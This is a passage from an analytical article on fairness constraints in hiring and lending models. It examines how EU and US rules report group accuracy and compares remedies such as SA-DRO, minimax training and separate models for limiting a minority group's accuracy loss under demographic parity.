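The EU AI Act comes much closer to requiring accuracy to be reported by group. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and assessing creditworthiness. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, and the companies that develop them, called providers, must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include performance for the specific groups of people the system is meant for, but only "when appropriate". Annex IV requires the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities to include accuracy for these groups as well as overall accuracy.

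Under these provisions, the provider of the constrained hiring tool might report an accuracy of 72.2% for the minority, 74.9% for the majority and 74.6% overall. These figures are far more informative than an impact ratio of 1.00, but they describe only the constrained model. A reader could easily attribute the modest 2.7-point gap to limited data on a small group. The figures don't show that the baseline model was more accurate for the minority than for the majority.

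Another part of Annex IV requires providers to document the trade-offs they made to comply with the Act, which would include giving up accuracy to reduce bias. This documentation might reveal the minority group's loss of accuracy. But the annex doesn't prescribe any figures for it, so a provider could probably comply by saying that a fairness constraint slightly lowered overall accuracy.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For those products, the amended Act also allows the Commission to limit the duties on accuracy and documentation where product law gives equivalent protection (marked-up text in Osborne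 Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where.

The Omnibus also expanded who may use sensitive data to look for bias. A provider can't count errors by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, which is special category data that companies generally may not process under EU data protection law. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends this exception to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The exception doesn't require anyone to measure accuracy by ethnicity.

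The exception also keeps the original Act's safeguards, one of which could hinder an auditor. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. If a provider defines the bias as a gap in selection rates, it has corrected the bias as soon as the rates match. It might then have to delete the group labels before anyone has checked how the correction affected accuracy for the minority group.

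### Disparate impact in US law

Under US civil rights law, a hiring practice that disproportionately screens out one group can be illegal if the job doesn't justify it, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. This is called disparate impact. Federal agencies have traditionally applied the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate, or an impact ratio below 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard.

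The baseline model in the example has a selection-rate ratio of 0.40 and fails the four-fifths rule badly, while the constrained model passes. An employer aiming only for a ratio of 0.8 could stop at selection rates of about 38.7% for the minority and 48.3% for the majority. Minority accuracy would then fall by 3.5 points instead of 7.3, but the rule does not measure either loss.

Accuracy matters at a later stage of a disparate-impact case. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Employers usually answer with a validity study, which compares candidates' results with their later performance at work. However, the 1978 text of the federal guidelines on employee selection doesn't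 require such a study if a procedure has no adverse impact. By removing the disparity, a parity constraint also removes the employer's main legal reason to check the tool's accuracy, even though that accuracy has fallen.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with several other agencies that April, affirmed that existing law applies to automated systems. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. His executive order can't repeal the statute, and Burrows argued in September 2026 that the statute's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers. Some states have added protections. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt,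 2026). Complying with these rules would not reveal how accurate a system is for a particular group.

### Face recognition and medical devices

Face recognition testing is the closest existing practice to a before-and-after comparison. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs developers' algorithms on its own collections of photographs. Its 2019 report on demographic effects covered 189 algorithms and gave error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. For many algorithms, the rate of false matches differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

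Developers often submit several versions over the years, and the institute tests them on the same kinds of photographs. If a developer added a fairness constraint between two versions and errors rose for a small group, a reader could see the rise in the published rates but not its cause. The institute can also include many photographs of a group that is rare in the population. Participation in the testing programme is voluntary, not legally required.

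In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for patient subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The recommendation covers only the submitted device, so the report would give a subgroup's accuracy but not whether a fairness constraint had lowered it.

### Why most rules stop at selection rates

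Testers in both of these fields can find out the right answer for everyone in the test, which isn't possible in hiring and lending. The institute knows who is in each photograph, and a biopsy can confirm or rule out a cancer. An employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. In a comment on the New York rule, posted under *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health said it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. Even if it filled every position, it could observe job performance for at most 3.5% of the applications. An auditor can calculate selection rates on the day of the decision, without waiting for outcomes.

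Privacy is another obstacle, and some objections come from groups the data is meant to protect. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) criticized the proposed Omnibus for making sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers, which it considers especially dangerous for people who already face discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies asked for the exception to stay narrow and strictly necessary. These concerns are serious, but errors in small groups are harder to detect when companies hold less group data.

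Accuracy losses in small groups are hard to report and expensive to measure. An accuracy figure for 17 people is mostly noise, and publishing detailed counts for so few could expose individuals. Measuring a loss also requires running two models and then waiting months or years for outcomes. The New York rule reduces the cost by letting employers share one audit based on pooled data, but this makes it harder to tell what any single employer's tool did. EU lawmakers gave a heavier-than-expected compliance burden as one reason for the Omnibus.

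Many of the errors that parity adds are approvals, which weakens the excuse that outcomes are missing for rejected people. In the hiring example, the baseline model selects 200 minority candidates, of whom 120 are qualified. The constrained model selects 470, of whom about 219 are qualified. With either model, the employer can eventually observe how the selected candidates perform if it hires them. The minority's success rate falls from 60% to 46.5%, while the majority's rises slightly. Only about 99 of the 270 extra minority selections succeed. Because this is fewer than half, minority accuracy must have fallen if the other selections stayed the same.

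A rule that required reporting each group's success rate among selected candidates, as well as its selection rate, would expose the minority's loss of accuracy with little extra effort. It would not expose the loss if the minority had started with the higher selection rate. The constraint would then cause more minority candidates to be wrongly rejected. Nobody observes how rejected candidates would have performed, and the success rate among the minority candidates still selected would rise.

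## Ways to limit the minority's loss

If a parity constraint lowers accuracy for a minority group, developers can change the weight each group gets in training, the constraint, the model or the data. Most of these changes either move errors to the majority or leave part of the gap in selection rates. Only a better model or better data can reduce errors without either effect.

We can easily compare the remedies using the earlier example of a lender with uncertain labels and a 10% minority. The lender's baseline model selects 20% of the minority and 50% of the majority. Closing this gap with as few total errors as possible lowers accuracy by 7.3 points for the minority and 0.09 points for the majority.

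### Changing the weights

Lei and colleagues designed an algorithm that gives a small group more influence on the common selection rate, called SA-DRO (sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimization). It trains the model for the worst mix of groups within a chosen distance of the real mix:

1. Set each group's weight to its share of the training data.
2. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted error plus the parity penalty.
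3. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that increases this sum, which usually means giving more weight to the group with the higher error rate.
4. If the weights are now too far from the real shares, move them back to the nearest permitted values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

With perfectly predictable labels and exact parity, a small increase in the minority's weight has no effect. The majority's base rate remains the best common selection rate until the minority's weight exceeds one half. The best rate then jumps to the midpoint between the two base rates, where both groups have the same error rate. Lei and colleagues measured distance by the χ² divergence, which for two groups is

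distance = (minority weight − p)² / (p(1 − p))

For a minority to reach a weight of one half, the permitted distance must be about 0.1 if the group is 35% of the data, 0.56 if it is 20% and 4.3 if it is 5%. A distance that protects one group may therefore do nothing for a smaller one.

In their experiments, Lei and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the distance. The table compares a strong parity penalty alone with the same penalty plus SA-DRO. The last column gives the midpoint between the two groups' negative rates in the unconstrained model.

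| Dataset and model | Overall accuracy | Minority negative rate | Majority negative rate | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 66.8% → 66.0% | 49.0% → 62.5% | 46.3% → 61.6% | 60.4% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 66.4% → 65.4% | 50.2% → 61.0% | 48.1% → 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Adult, neural network | 83.2% → 82.5% | 77.3% → 84.6% | 75.0% → 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 80.6% → 80.1% | 69.8% → 78.3% | 67.9% → 76.2% | 77.8% |

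SA-DRO moved both groups' rates from near the majority's original rate to near the midpoint, and overall accuracy fell by another 0.5 to 1 point. On COMPAS, the neural network gave a different prediction to at least 92 of the 600 people in the majority. These results show how predictions changed for each group, but they don't include accuracy by group, so they don't show how the errors were distributed.

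The federated test on Adult gives more direct evidence. SA-DRO raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.3% for the client that had lost 7.7 points under the parity penalty, while the other clients' accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.6%. Part of this 4.5-point recovery may come from looser parity, because the gap in selection rates within that client grew from 2.2 to 4.1 points, but looser parity probably explains no more than two points of it.

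SA-DRO helped much less in a similar test on CelebA. Parity lowered the first client's accuracy from 94.8% to 65.6%, and SA-DRO raised it only to 69.0%. A model that this client trained alone under the same penalty reached 69.7%, so the majority's influence on the shared model accounted for only a small part of the loss.

### Minimizing the worst group's error

Minimax training goes further than SA-DRO and minimizes the error rate of whichever group has the highest one. If labels are perfectly predictable and parity is exact, each group's error rate is the distance from its base rate to the common selection rate r. The larger of the two distances is smallest midway between the base rates a and b:

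r = (a + b) / 2

Setting the common rate midway between the two groups' base rates makes each group's error rate half the gap between them. For the earlier lender, with a 5% minority and base rates of 10% and 40%, the common rate is 25% and each group's error rate is 15%. This halves the minority's loss but adds 19 errors in the majority for each one it prevents in the minority.

When labels are uncertain, each minority error avoided adds far fewer majority errors, because the majority has borderline applicants. In the example with a 10% minority, minimax training lowers the minority's threshold to 0.275 and raises the majority's to 0.575, which gives both groups an accuracy of 74.4%. Compared with the parity solution that has the lowest total error, the minority has about 22 fewer errors and the majority about 43 more. Overall accuracy falls by only another 0.2 points.

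*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for the version without a parity constraint. Each round trains a model with the current group weights, then multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with its error rate. The final model picks at random among the models from all rounds. With two groups, about 3,500 rounds guarantee a worst-group error within one percentage point of the minimum. The guarantee assumes that each round finds the best possible model for its weights. This is realistic for least-squares regression, but training a classifier requires approximations.

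The minimax algorithm needs group labels only during training, so it can produce a model that doesn't use them to make predictions. The groups may overlap. A minimax model is at least as accurate for every group as any model of the same type that equalizes error rates. If the equal-error model has a 20% error rate for every group, the minimax model's error rate is at most 20% for every group.

With three or more groups, models with the same worst-group error can have very different error rates for the other groups. If only the worst-group error matters, error rates of 30%, 25% and 10% are as good as 30%, 12% and 10%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimizing the second-highest error rate, then the third-highest, and so on.

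Minimax training maximizes the accuracy of the worst-off group, but it doesn't limit how far a group's accuracy falls below the baseline model's. In the uncertain-label example, the minority starts at 79.5% and the majority at 75%. Equalizing them at 74.4% lowers the minority's accuracy by 5.1 points and the majority's by 0.6. If a minority starts with much higher accuracy than the majority, minimax training may not protect it at all.

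### Changing the constraint

Instead of requiring equal rates, a developer can require a minimum rate for every group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes such minimums for selection rates, precision or true positive rates, mainly because lowering one group's rate then never helps to satisfy the constraint. The paper compares three threshold adjustments on the Adult dataset, where an unconstrained classifier selected women much less often than men:

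- Standard demographic parity raised women's selection rate and lowered men's.
- Full levelling up raised women's rate to men's original rate and left men's decisions alone.
- Partial levelling up raised women's rate only as far as standard parity did, again without changing men's decisions.

Only standard parity lowered men's accuracy. Partial levelling up kept more overall accuracy than standard parity but left a gap in selection rates, while full levelling up closed the gap but lowered overall accuracy more. Women's accuracy stayed above men's or close to it. The paper measured these results on training data because test data would have added noise.

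The method protects men, who are the larger group in this dataset. Under partial levelling up, women have the same selection rate as under standard parity, so group thresholds give them the same decisions and errors. Full levelling up gives them more errors. A minimum selection rate therefore reduces the minority's accuracy loss only if it is below the rate that parity would impose.

A minimum selection rate protects a minority much more when the minority starts with the higher selection rate. If the lender's minority began at 50% and its majority at 20%, a minimum of 35% would require no change for the minority. The majority would lose 2.25 points of accuracy, and overall accuracy would fall by almost as much because the majority is 90% of the population.

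Capping each group's accuracy loss relative to the baseline model protects the minority more directly. A second algorithm from Diana and colleagues minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error rate below a chosen limit. The algorithm gives a group extra weight while the group's error rate is above the limit and removes that weight once the rate falls below it. A developer could set a separate limit for each group, equal to the group's baseline error rate plus the permitted loss, and add a parity penalty.

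The simplest change is to allow a small gap in selection rates, because closing the last few percentage points reduces accuracy the most. The table shows these options applied to the lender with a 10% minority.

| Rule | Remaining gap (points) | Minority loss (points) | Majority loss (points) | Overall loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity, fewest total errors | 0 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
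| Exact parity, lowest worst-group error | 0 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Exact parity, equal losses | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Minimum selection rate of 50% | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Minimum selection rate of 35% | 15 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loss of at most 1 point per group | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap of up to 5 points | 5 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Minimax training limits the minority's loss by adding errors in the majority, and a five-point tolerance limits it to the same amount by leaving a gap. The one-point cap narrows the gap from 30 points to 10, but it is hard to enforce. With only 100 minority applicants in the test data, as in the worked audit, the margin of error would be several times larger than the cap.

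### Separate models for each group

A single model may have to compromise between groups even without a parity constraint. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example in which a high value of the only useful feature means a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other. No linear model can be more than 50% accurate for both groups, even with group membership as an input, but a separate model for each group would classify everyone correctly.

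One method trains a set of classifiers for each group, one for every possible number of positive predictions. It then compares every combination of one classifier per group and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss, a score that can include both errors and the gap in selection rates. A developer can weight the two groups equally in this score instead of by size, which would shift errors from the minority to the majority.

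Some joint losses reward levelling down. Suppose the loss is (1 − λ) times the sum of two groups' error rates plus λ times the difference between them. If λ is above one half, the loss falls when the more accurate group gets worse. At exactly one half, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the higher error rate. Dwork and colleagues compare using a larger λ to deliberately misteaching the stronger students to close a performance gap.

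Separate models need enough data on each group. To help small groups, Dwork and colleagues also trained each group's model on the other groups' data, at a reduced weight chosen by testing. They tested this on dozens of public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of group membership. The separate models often did better than a single model, but without the other groups' data they did significantly worse on a number of datasets. Every group in these tests had at least 100 members, so the results don't cover very small minorities.

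Some jurisdictions also prohibit using different classifiers for different protected groups in tasks such as hiring, according to Dwork and colleagues.

Without using demographic labels, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, jointly train a neural network that divides people into groups by their features and a separate classifier for each group. The training objective rewards divisions in which each group's classifier is more accurate for that group than a single model for everyone or another group's classifier. With two learned groups, overall accuracy was higher than the single model's on all five real datasets, for example 83.4% compared with 81.3% on Adult.

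Dividing people by a demographic attribute worked less well. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, separate models for men and women had an accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 70.7% for the single model and 74.2% for the learned groups. Too little data in each group could explain the lower accuracy.

However, the method guarantees no harm only to the groups it learns, and a demographic minority may be spread across several of them. Its members could lose accuracy even if every learned group gains. Cai and colleagues also had to penalize unequal group sizes, because the network otherwise tended to put most people in one group. With that penalty, a 5% minority is unlikely to get its own classifier. The method doesn't impose demographic parity, so it is an alternative to the constraint and not a way to satisfy it.

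### Correcting only one group's predictions

Another option is to apply a fairness method to one group and keep the original predictions for the other. Chen and colleagues tested this with MirrorFair, which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy. In 32 tabular tasks, they compared applying it only to the unprivileged group with applying it to everyone.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in 28 of the tasks, rose in two and fell in two. The privileged group kept more of its favourable predictions, but the selection-rate gap was wider in 16 tasks and narrower in only one. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3, which matters if loans or places are scarce.

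Chen and colleagues present this as a way to help one group without harming another. It doesn't reduce a minority's accuracy loss if the minority is the unprivileged group, because that group's predictions are the same as before. In 31 of the 32 tasks, the unprivileged group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

A cruder rule lowers the unprivileged group's threshold until its selection rate matches the privileged group's. In the same tests, the rule's overall accuracy was lower than MirrorFair's in 24 tasks and higher in none. In the lender's case, this rule is the 50% minimum in the table, which gives the minority its largest loss.

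To avoid any loss of accuracy for the minority, the lender would have to adjust only the majority's predictions, lowering the majority's selection rate from 50% to 20%. Accuracy would then fall by 9 points for the majority and 8.1 points overall. This would also be levelling down, since no minority applicant would gain a loan.

### Changing the data

More data on the minority can reduce its errors without adding any for the majority. Zietlow and colleagues recommend measuring each group's accuracy on separate data, collecting more examples from the least accurate group, and repeating. This works best when variance causes most of the errors, as in large image classifiers. The returns diminish as the data grows. Diana and colleagues prove a bound in which the gap between a group's training error and its error on new cases shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving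 the gap takes about four times as many.

If new examples aren't available, a developer can generate synthetic ones. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend photographs that share a label, and repeatedly added blends for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. They tested this on CelebA with 160,000 training images and averaged the results over 32 predicted attributes. For each attribute, they divided people into four groups by gender and whether they had the attribute.

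| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 87.4% | 61.7% |
| Synthetic images for all groups | 87.3% | 61.8% |
| Synthetic images for the worst group | 85.8% | 68.1% |

Synthetic images for all groups barely helped, so the improvement came from concentrating on the worst group. This is close to reweighting, and it similarly lowered overall accuracy. With 10,000 images and two groups defined only by gender, overall and worst-group accuracy both rose, but by less than 0.3 points. Synthetic data can also hurt the minority, as it did in the decision-tree results of Suleymanov and colleagues.

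Better features can also limit the minority's loss, because they give the model more information about each person. A lender might add data on rent payments for applicants with short credit histories. This takes time and money, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* warns that it isn't always possible for a system that is already well designed.

### When base rates differ and parity must be exact

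Even perfect data can't remove the minority's loss if the true base rates differ and the lender must satisfy demographic parity exactly, because the lower bound on combined error still applies. In the example with uncertain labels, 24.5% of the minority and 50% of the majority would repay. Even if the lender found features that predicted every repayment correctly, it would have to make some wrong decisions to approve both groups at the same rate.

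| Information and rule | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current features, no constraint | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Current features, parity with fewest total errors | 72.2% | 74.9% |
| Perfect features, no constraint | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect features, parity with fewest total errors | 74.5% | 100% |
| Perfect features, parity with lowest worst-group error | 87.3% | 87.3% |

If the lender had perfect information and chose the parity policy with the fewest total errors, accuracy under parity would rise by only 2.3 points for the minority, compared with 25 for the majority. The minority's loss relative to the baseline would grow from 7.3 points to 25.5. The lender would know exactly which minority applicants would default but would have to approve many of them anyway to satisfy parity.

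More data and separate models still help here, but they can remove only the errors above the lower bound. A looser tolerance or a lower minimum rate is ruled out because it leaves a gap between the groups. Weighting the groups differently still works, whether through SA-DRO, minimax training or a loss cap high enough to be compatible with parity. In the last row of the table, this raises the minority's accuracy by almost 13 points and lowers the majority's by the same amount. Because the majority is nine times larger, overall accuracy falls from 97.5% to 87.3%.
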